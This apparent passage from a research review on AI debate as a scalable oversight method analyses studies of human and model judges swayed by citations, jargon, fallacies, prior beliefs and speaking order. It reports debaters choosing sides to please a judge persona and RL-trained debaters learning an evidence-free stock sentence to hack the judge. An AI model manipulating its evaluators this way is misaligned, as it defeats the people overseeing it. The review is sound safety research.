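| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 51% | 75% |

As in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, only the false answers were rewritten to be persuasive. But the two tests used the same dataset, and Claude picked nearly every true answer when the false one merely sounded confident. This makes its 20-point drop with invented citations hard to attribute to a lack of knowledge. The rewritten answers may also have contained extra false claims, so the citations' authority may not explain the whole drop.

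The 99% doesn't show that Claude is immune to a confident tone. TruthfulQA is an old public dataset that is familiar to newer models, and a judge that can already answer a question has little need to rely on tone. An assertive debater might have more influence on a question the judge can't answer.

The warning to watch for authority bias helped all three judges, but in this test a judge could improve just by voting against whichever answer had citations. Yin and colleagues also had the judges review their own verdicts, which corrected 28 of Claude's 106 mistakes, compared with 62 for the warning. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labeled its original verdict unbiased.

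Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, used the crossed design that these experiments lack. They presented true and false claims with a real citation, an invented citation or no citation. Across seven models, adding either kind of citation raised the rate of hallucination. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, a combination missing from tests that attach citations only to false answers. The prestige of the cited journal or venue made almost no difference, so the models seem to have reacted more to the presence of a citation than to the standing of its source.

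## Rhetorical manipulations with human judges (Brown University, 2026)

Gefei Liu and colleagues gave a persuasive device, such as technical jargon, to the side accusing the real culprit of a crime in some debates and to the side accusing an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side.

### Four mysteries and four devices

The stories come from a website of short detective puzzles, which Del and Fishel (2022), in *True Detective*, turned into a reasoning test for language models. Readers solve 47% of the puzzles on average, and guessing would solve about 24%. Del and Fishel accept that some puzzles may be badly defined. Liu and colleagues used four of the puzzles. In every debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused a "rival", the innocent suspect with the highest number of guilty votes minus innocent votes from the website's readers.

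In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, a hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a party and it disappears. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The rival suspect is Colonel Barrow, who wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Participants read only the debate, not the story, so they relied on the two sides for the facts.

Language models wrote the debates to a fixed plan. Each side retold the story, argued that its own suspect was guilty, and then argued that the opponent's suspect was innocent. Each of the four stories had 17 debates, for 68 in all. One debate per story used no rhetorical devices. In each of the other 16, one side used one of four devices, with two versions of each combination of device and side.

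The first device was anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to judge later information against their starting point. The speaker picked one point from its opening and kept asking whether the opponent's evidence outweighed it. In the fallacy debates, the speaker used one of seven common reasoning errors, such as a straw man, which attacks an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim. In the jargon debates, the speaker described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. In one example from the instructions, a discrepancy in a witness's story becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency".

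The last device was length. The speaker added a second reason why its suspect was guilty and a second reason why the other suspect was innocent, which lengthened the accusation and rebuttal from eight sentences to twelve.

Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches the same whether or not the other side used a rhetorical device. This isolates the device's effect, but it also means that the opponent never objects to a straw man or asks what the jargon means. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway judges "even when an opposing side has the opportunity to respond". In these debates the opponent could answer the accusation but not the device, so the experiment probably overstates how well fallacies would work against a capable opponent.

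### Separating influence from correctness

Liu and colleagues could compare debates about the same crime with the rhetorical device on opposite sides, whereas Agarwal and Khanna made only the false answers persuasive. If more people blame the colonel when his accuser uses the jargon than when Fiona's accuser does, the difference can't come from the facts of the case or from who is guilty.

To measure this, they fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance that a judge chooses Side A:

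P(judge chooses A) = σ(α + βX), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

X is 1 if Side A uses the device, −1 if Side B uses it and 0 if neither does. The constant α captures any general preference for Side A. The coefficient β measures how far a device moves the log-odds toward the side that uses it. The formula omits correctness because each device is on the culprit's side in half of the manipulated debates.

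The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. In percentage points, the shift is half the difference between the two manipulated cases:

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

With these estimates, the predicted chance of choosing Side A is 69.3% when A uses the device and 52.0% when B does. The difference is about 17 points, or a shift of 8.6 points toward the side using the device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

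### What the pooled shift means

| Device | Judges | Chose Side A | Predicted by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Side A | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| On neither side | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| On Side B | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

The regression assumes that a device helps either side equally on the log-odds scale, but the raw effects look unequal. Compared with debates without devices, Side B did 21 points better when it used one, while Side A did 4 points worse when it used one. The 8.6-point shift is the average of these two changes. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the difference between the sides could be due to chance. Still, the experiment provides stronger evidence that it matters which side has a device than that adding one to a plain debate helps the side using it.

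Almost none of this shows in overall accuracy. The published counts imply that judges were right about 51% of the time without rhetorical devices and 52% with them. But they were right roughly 60% of the time when a device was on the culprit's side and 43% when it was on the rival's.

The overall figures are also barely better than chance. Michael and colleagues' judges, who had practiced and could question the debaters, were right in 84% of human debates. The Brown study recruited participants from an online research platform, offered them a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict, and had them read a short exchange they couldn't influence. Judges with so little information have more reason to rely on presentation. Even if a rhetorical device shifted the log-odds by the same amount in every debate, it would change fewer verdicts where the evidence was clearer. At 90% accuracy, a β of 0.366 would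 shift the result by only about 3 percentage points.

The registered plan excluded people who failed a comprehension or attention check but didn't define either check. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 people, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words per minute. The missing definitions probably matter less than the small number of stories. The interval around the 8.6 points reflects uncertainty about the judges, but is little help in predicting how the devices would work in a fifth mystery, let alone in a scientific dispute.

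### The four devices separately

| Device | Judges | Shift toward the side using it | 95% interval | p, uncorrected | p, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |

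None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect on its own. With about 75 judges per device, the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more, so these results don't show that any device is harmless. They also don't support ranking the devices, because a test for differences between the four found no significant difference (p = .956).

Length has the largest estimated effect, but it is the weakest evidence of exploitation because the longer side also presented more evidence. One participant chose the side accusing the colonel, explaining that it "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". The pockets are the second reason to suspect him in the researchers' published list for this story, and only the longer version of the accusation added material of this kind. This participant seems to have responded to an additional argument that happened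 to support the wrong answer.

The overall result holds without the debates that tested length. The average shift for the other three devices is about 7.8 points, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 14. This still supports the claim that style and bad reasoning sway human judges, but the evidence is weaker than the published result (p = .002).

### Judges who noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating and which side seemed more biased. Of those who judged manipulated debates, 55% reported at least some bias, but so did 49% of those who judged plain debates. Only 88 of the 297 people who saw a device correctly identified the side using it, and 33 identified the device. Judges identified length most often, at 21%, compared with about 8% for each of the other devices.

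Judges who correctly identified the side with the device chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing bias may lead judges to discount an argument. However, judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdicts, so they may have been more inclined to call a side biased because they had just rejected it. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody had noticed anything while reading. Asking during the debate, or warning a random half of the judges beforehand, would separate the two explanations.

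Spotting the biased side didn't make people more accurate either. Those who spotted it were right 52% of the time, and those who didn't were right 51% of the time. This makes sense because the experiment was crossed, so the side using the rhetorical device was correct half the time. A judge who distrusts a speaker for using jargon will reject good arguments along with bad ones. To become more accurate, the judge would have to ignore the jargon and weigh the evidence.

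People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and the odds of siding with the device rose by 19% with each point of confidence (p = .048). Familiarity with the particular device made no difference. People who said they knew detective stories well were less accurate than those who didn't (42% against 58%, p = .048). Liu and colleagues tested many such relationships, so a few results just under .05 could easily be due to chance.

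The researchers also analyzed 242 explanations written by judges. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 43 of 56 cases (77%), compared with 86 of 186 (46%) for the rest. The researchers suggest that directing judges' attention to such evidence might help them, but acknowledge that it appeared mostly in two stories. Nearly all of the advantage comes from *The Diamond Necklace*, where judges who cited physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, judges who cited it were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%).

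In that story, the main physical clue, a set of heel marks, points to the thief. A judge who cites the marks is in effect saying they believed Fiona's accuser, so the high accuracy may show only which side they found convincing. In a story where the physical evidence pointed to the wrong suspect, the same advice could make judges less accurate. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from the devices either. Among those who relied on it in manipulated debates, 69% sided with the device, compared with 62% of all judges who explained their verdicts in such debates.

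### Speaking order or story difficulty

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). The gap was larger in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as position bias, which would mean that judges in this experiment favored the first speaker, whereas voters on debate.org had more often sided with the last.

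But Side A always spoke first, and the side accusing the culprit was Side A in two stories and Side B in the other two. Comparing debates where the accuser spoke first with those where it spoke second therefore also compares two different pairs of stories. If debates about the second pair were harder to judge, accuracy would have dropped in the same way without any position bias. The plain debates can't show which explanation is right, since there was only one per story.

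The table gives some clues about how hard each case was. It shows the culprit's share of website readers' guilty votes for the two suspects, and how many correct verdicts six model judges gave on the plain debate. The last column covers the participants who explained their verdicts.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Readers' votes for culprit | Model judges correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
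| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

By either measure, the stories in which the correct side spoke second were no harder than the others. This makes a real preference for the first speaker more plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Website readers had the whole story, while the participants saw only the facts chosen for the debate, and the model judges may also have had position biases. Four stories are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by preparing each debate in both argument orders.

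The confounding of order and story doesn't undermine the 8.6-point shift, because every story had as many debates with the device on Side A as on Side B. A preference for the first speaker, or an unusually misleading story, therefore affects both groups equally.

### From chosen devices to debaters' own habits

Liu and colleagues selected the 68 debates by their effect on model judges. They first tested the manipulated debates on six of these judges, and kept a debate only if the device moved at least one judge toward the side using it and moved none the other way. In the final set, the six judges chose the culprit in 78% of their verdicts when the device was on the culprit's side and in 28% when it was on the rival's. The selection produced much of that 50-point swing.

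The 17-point swing among people is harder to dismiss, because the researchers chose the debates before any participants had judged them. But the estimate is for debates that had already worked on model judges, so an average attempt at jargon or anchoring may well have less effect. The screening resembles best-of-N sampling, so the result may be a fair guide to how debaters selected against model judges would affect people. To find out how much the screening mattered, the researchers would also have to show people some of the rejected debates.

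The experiment is good evidence that people are susceptible to these devices, at least when they know little about a case and nobody challenges the device. It is much weaker evidence about whether debaters would choose to use them, because the researchers told the models to do so. A debater told only to win might never use anchoring, or might find something more effective that nobody thought to test.

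In *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model competed against people in Oxford-style debates, and five people rated each anonymized debate. They generally scored the model above its human opponents on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about equal on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality. This hints that a model's ordinary style can be more confident and formal than people's even when its evidence is no better. The model won 51.2% of its debates, so its better presentation didn't bring many extra wins in this competition.

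When only one side used a rhetorical device, people in the Brown experiment chose that side 59% of the time, an advantage of about 60 Elo points. Training that rewards winning could reinforce the use of such devices, but Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters.

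## Judges who already hold an opinion (2025 and 2026 studies)

The people who judged the detective debates had no reason to suspect any particular character before they started reading, but on many real questions judges already lean one way. A debater assigned the side the judge favors may win with a weak case, and a debater free to choose may pick the side the judge will like.

A judge's prior opinion isn't always a bias, since a well-informed judge should need strong evidence to give one up. Debaters can exploit the opinion when it is wrong, or when it makes the judge weigh the same evidence differently depending on which side the evidence supports.

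### Mainstream and skeptical views of COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Judges could question it over three rounds, and gave an answer before and after each session.

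| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges, who already accept the scientific consensus, and skeptics both gained about 7 points from before to after a debate. The study's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, are debate's leads over consultancy. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and skeptics better, though this difference might be due to chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction).

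The skeptics also started only about two to four points behind. They evidently could infer little from their general views about whether a particular claim was true, so the experiment is a mild test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken prior.

Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24% of debates and 38% of consultancies. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Skeptics changed their answer in 28% of debates and 35% of consultancies, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges' confidence in the correct answer rose by about 15 points in both groups after debates. After consultancies, it rose 7 points among skeptics and fell 13 points among mainstream judges.

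In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges gave in about 60% of the time when a consultant disagreed with them, which doesn't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that such a consultant often meets resistance. Consultants argued unopposed, and correct ones had some advantage. A correct consultant changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and an incorrect consultant changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right.

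Debate also improved the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

The comparison with consultancy is flawed, however, because the debate judges were more practiced and probably more careful. All 68 people did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their similar starting accuracy suggests that they knew no more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at evaluating arguments. The gain in accuracy during a debate doesn't depend on this comparison, though less careful judges might gain less.

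The experiment doesn't rule out authority bias. The researchers gave the models factual sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation sources for the false version. Both sides could cite web addresses, but the judges had no access to the linked articles. Two models that classified the persuasion strategies found appeals to conflicting evidence in 67% of debates and very few attempts to build rapport or encourage empathy. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate encourages reasoning from evidence. But a quotation from a misinformation site also counts as an appeal to evidence, so the classification can't show whether the citations deserved the judges' trust.

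### Model judges with borrowed opinions

Rahman and colleagues repeated the debates with GPT-4o as the judge, sometimes instructing it to play a person with the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. With these personas, it was right 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about the persona and 78.5% when they knew about it. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

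The debaters' knowledge of the judge's beliefs therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy. Since both sides had this knowledge, any benefit from pandering may have canceled out. A better test would give this knowledge only to the debater defending the wrong answer.

It is also doubtful that the personas gave the model human-like biases. In debates, the persona judges agreed with the people they were matched to 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the judge without a persona (67.9%). Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Persona prompts raised this model's accuracy on these claims, but that is weak evidence of how a skeptical person would respond.

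Only models judged the study's second topic, climate change. Consultants swayed them strongly in both directions, while debate kept their accuracy steadier. GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on whether the correct debater spoke first. About 80% of the climate claims were true, so a judge that accepted every claim would have scored about 80%.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let debaters choose a side after reading a description of the judge. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers measured what each of four models believed by asking every question five times and then again in different words. They dropped any question on which a model's answer changed with the wording, leaving 145 of 300.

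The researchers then wrote a judge persona that conflicted with the model's answer. If a model put duty ahead of retribution, for example, its judge was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their measured belief and chose the side this judge would favor. Without a persona, the models rarely switched sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, when they had no opponent, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often in debates.

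This is clear evidence that debaters cater to a judge when they can. It doesn't show that catering works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective and never played the persona. It also can't show a loss of accuracy, because the questions have no correct answers. Choosing the side an audience prefers is an obvious move for a model asked to persuade. In most of the other experiments, debaters can't choose their side, though they could still frame their case to suit the judge.

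The four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own beliefs, and the researchers see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who wrote them or what the writer believed, it preferred those that went against the writer's belief. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence.

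The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have usually shared the debaters' beliefs, which would explain both results. It gave the same answer to a question about 85% of the time in debates, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers think its own beliefs influenced many verdicts. Chat models go through similar training and probably share many moral opinions. A debater defending its own belief would then usually be defending the judge's too, and could win with a worse argument. To test this, the researchers would have to measure the judge's opinions and look at the questions where they differ from the debater's.

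### The advantage of speaking second

The same experiment compared simultaneous debate, the format Khan and colleagues used, with sequential debate, in which the second speaker reads the first speaker's new speech before replying and speaks last. The judge significantly favored the second speaker in every pairing of models except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the judge were unbiased and the debaters equally good, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290 debates in each pairing, usually within 17 either way.

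Carro and colleagues call this a bias in the judge, but part of the effect may come from better closing speeches, as with the debate.org exchanges. The researchers couldn't check this by swapping the speeches, because the replies would no longer have made sense.

The choice of sides may also have contributed to the second speaker's advantage. One model chose first, often taking the side that suited the imaginary judge. Its opponent got the other side, which was often the one the models believed and probably the one the real judge preferred. If the model that chose also tended to speak first, the second speaker would have won more often even if speaking order had no effect.

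The direction of order effects isn't consistent across experiments. Liu and colleagues found signs that people favored the first speaker in the detective debates. Randomly assigning sides keeps a second-speaker advantage from favoring falsehood, but in training that advantage would still reward debaters for speaking second rather than for a good argument. Simultaneous speeches avoid most of the problem, and Carro and colleagues used them in their next study.

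### How far debate corrected 507 people

In that study, published in 2026, Carro and colleagues returned to questions with correct answers. The study has ten specific questions about each of ten scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half of the participants began with a false general belief like this one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each participant judged only one session.

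Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate group gained 16 points, but it started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points.

The published percentages match group sizes of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups this small, the ten-point difference in starting accuracy could easily be due to chance. So could the nine-point difference at the end, which has a rough 95% interval from 6 points in consultancy's favor to 24 in debate's. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% also isn't clearly better than guessing.

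Two other groups also read a debate before moving on to a group discussion, so their results offer a check on the first group's. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. They started close to 50%, so random guessing can't explain much of this increase. That makes about 10 points a better estimate of the gain than 16. With the groups combined, debate's final lead over consultancy is also about 10 points, and could still be due to chance.

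The researchers showed another group of judges a debate on one question and then asked them about a related question. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly above chance. If the effect is real, the judges revised their general belief as well as picking the better speech.

Judges' confidence was a better indicator of whether they were correct here than in the detective debates. Only about 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after the debate, and 75% of those judges were correct.

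The researchers limited some of the usual tricks by capping speeches at 100 words and swapping the order of the arguments in half of the debates. They didn't vary tone or technical language, so the study can't show whether the remaining errors came from style, a prior belief the judge wouldn't give up or a good argument for the wrong answer. They also required the debater with the false answer to stay consistent with the false general belief. A debater that had to imply supersonic aircraft never existed may have been easier to beat than one free to concede the obvious facts and mislead on the details.

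### Model judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also tested model judges, with and without a system prompt that assigned them a general belief. The table shows three judges' accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

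Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly after debate (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but not significantly (p = .068), and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. These judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little to their accuracy and might confuse them. The smaller Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell much further, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

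Debate helped GPT-5.2 when it had no assigned belief and hurt it when it had a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed judges further toward their assigned belief, and accuracy among those with a true belief rose from 91% to 93%. Consultancy pushed judges away from their assigned belief. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among those with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with a false one. The difference probably arises because a debate always contains arguments for the judge's assigned belief, while a consultant assigned the other side supplies none.

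People do something similar when they accept evidence that suits them and look for flaws in the rest. But a model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 13% on instruction is playing a role. Its prompt told it to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found these instructions contradictory. Arguments that supported the assigned perspective may have helped the model stay in that role, in which case the decline is better evidence of instruction-following than of persuasion.

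### Panels and juries

In the studies covered so far, each judge decided alone, so a debater only had to find one judge's weaknesses. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), makes a theoretical case for juries. According to Carro and colleagues, the argument is that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk because its members are less likely to share the same errors.

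The underlying arithmetic is old. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy when judges are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. A shared bias can remove the benefit even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a misleading argument fools most judges on half the questions, so that each judge is right 30% of the time on those and 90% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 59% of the time.

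Voting produced the largest gains among people. Majority verdicts went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both). The researchers calculated these figures by combining individual verdicts already collected. Individuals in the same sample went from about 47% to 61%. Much of voting's larger gain therefore comes from a lower starting point, as the formula predicts for judges who begin below 50%. After the debate, voting was only about one to four points more accurate than individuals. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterward.

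Model panels did no better. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance, and seven copies weren't significantly more accurate than three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

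When the copies discussed the question without having to agree, a judge in the minority often switched to the majority's view. The table shows how often this happened when the minority judge's assigned belief was true and when it was false.

| Panel | Minority with true belief | Minority with false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
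| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, even though in the three-judge panels the correct minorities reported higher confidence than the incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. They also suggest that the prompts may have instilled the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a judge told to defend something false may treat refusing to change its answer as part of the role. In a three-judge analysis that adjusted for confidence, the difference between correct and incorrect minorities wasn't statistically significant (p = .22).

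Varied panels reversed the pattern, clearly with seven judges and less certainly with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of varied seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is the best experimental support for the diversity argument, but the varied panels mixed both models and demographic personas, so the benefit could come from either. The researchers didn't test voting in varied panels, which would have been the most direct test of a diverse jury.

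Different models can still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. Disagreement among judges doesn't necessarily make a jury reliable either. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates. The researchers treated this as a sign of unreliability and based their main conclusions on other evidence.

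The jury proposal is meant for debaters that look for a judge's weak points, but none of these panels faced such a debater. Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned statements without knowing the judges' beliefs, so the results describe how panels perform on average. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case crucial. A debater trained against a jury would have a reason to search for errors its members still share, and even a varied panel that does well on ordinary questions might fail on questions that expose those errors.

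## Debaters trained by preference optimization (Arnesen et al., 2024)

In the experiments so far, researchers made debaters more persuasive by choosing among their speeches or rewriting their prompts. Training changes the model itself, so the model can learn to repeat a trick that wins a few verdicts. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael took this approach in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model to win debates about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, and the judge became slightly more accurate.

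### An earlier attempt with Claude 2

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had already used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on these stories. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's. The main reward for a speech was the judge's log-odds in favor of the debater's answer, so one side gained exactly what the other lost.

The first runs trained only the debaters, who soon began arguments for wrong answers with a stock sentence. In it, they conceded that the other answer might look right at first glance but claimed that the passage better supported their own. Radhakrishnan described this as a simple stylistic cue that the judge really liked. The sentence fits any question and contains no evidence, so this is a clear case of judge hacking, although the write-up doesn't report how many verdicts it changed.

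The problem disappeared once Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. A judge trained this way can learn that a stock opening often introduces a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained on the same questions without the debates stayed at about 67%.

The improvement seems to have come from better judging. For any given judge, more persuasive debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. Accuracy also depended heavily on which side had the stronger debater, though the trained judge handled mismatches better.

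### From debates to preference pairs

Arnesen et al. first fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human judges' verdicts from the experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al., then left it unchanged. Without this fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, though only half of them were defending the correct answer.

The debaters started as Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the published transcripts, the original model opens with "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge" and quotes nothing from the story. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate 2,574 speeches by human debaters and by Khan and colleagues' strongest GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

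The model then debated copies of itself over two rounds. In each debate, one side wrote two versions of its first speech, then two versions of its second speech for each first speech. The judge scored the four resulting debates. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, and a first speech's score was the average over the two debates that included it. This produced three pairs of speeches, each pair defending the same answer at the same point in the debate.

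Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to make a model more likely to write the better speech, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches have scores c₁ and c₂, the target preference for the first is

p = σ(γ(c₁ − c₂)), where σ is the same logistic function as in the Brown University regression.

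The model's current preference is

q = σ(β[log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))]).

Here π(y) is the model's current probability of writing speech y, and π₀(y) is its probability before DPO. Training minimizes −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. A small extra term raises the probability of the better speech. The researchers set γ to 7 and β to 0.5.

Suppose one opening speech leads to final confidences of 70% and 60%, and the other to 50% and 40%. These average to scores of 65% and 45%, so the target preference is σ(1.4), or 80%. To match it, the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's has to become about 16 times what it was before DPO. Ordinary DPO would set the target at 100%, which no finite ratio can reach.

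The researchers ran this process twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The correct answers played no part in the reward.

### Win rates and judge accuracy

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, the model won 31% of its debates against an average version from the training run. After DPO, it won 67% of these debates and beat the SFT model 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when two copies of the DPO model debated each other than when two copies of the SFT model did (p < 10⁻⁶).

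Arnesen et al. give no confidence interval for this 4-point gain. They tested 433 questions, and one debate per question couldn't produce such a small p-value from a change of that size, so the test must include repeated debates on the same questions. Those repeats add little evidence about whether the gain would carry over to new stories.

Persuasiveness rose much more than accuracy. An 82.5% win rate corresponds to an Elo gain of about 270 points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the gap between a debater's ratings on the correct and wrong sides would have grown by only about 40 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers decided each match by averaging the judge's confidence over both assignments of sides. Still, they suggest that training also made arguments for wrong answers considerably more persuasive. Either better quotations or tricks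 could explain this.

When the earlier model could choose which side to argue, it chose the wrong answer 34% of the time. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on those questions too, so the gain can't come entirely from models arguing better for what they already believe.

Trained consultants persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36% before training, with no clear change in the judge's accuracy. Since half of the consultants argued for the correct answer, an unbiased judge should agree with about half of them. Some of the increase may therefore have come from correcting the judge's initial distrust.

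The researchers also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. These are the average accuracies across the training run:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, from models trained without an opponent | 75% |
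| Debate | Both sides together, from models trained against an opponent | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over single consultancy comes from judges reading both sides. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were just as accurate after one-round debates. This gives little support to the idea that debaters who lie lose because their opponents refute them.

Training against an opponent may still have helped. In the one-round version, debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge, but debaters from the second half of training led the judge to more accurate verdicts than almost all versions of the consultants. Arnesen's *NYU Debate Training Update* (2024) reported an earlier one-round experiment with larger models, which found no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.38).

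### Looking for exploitation

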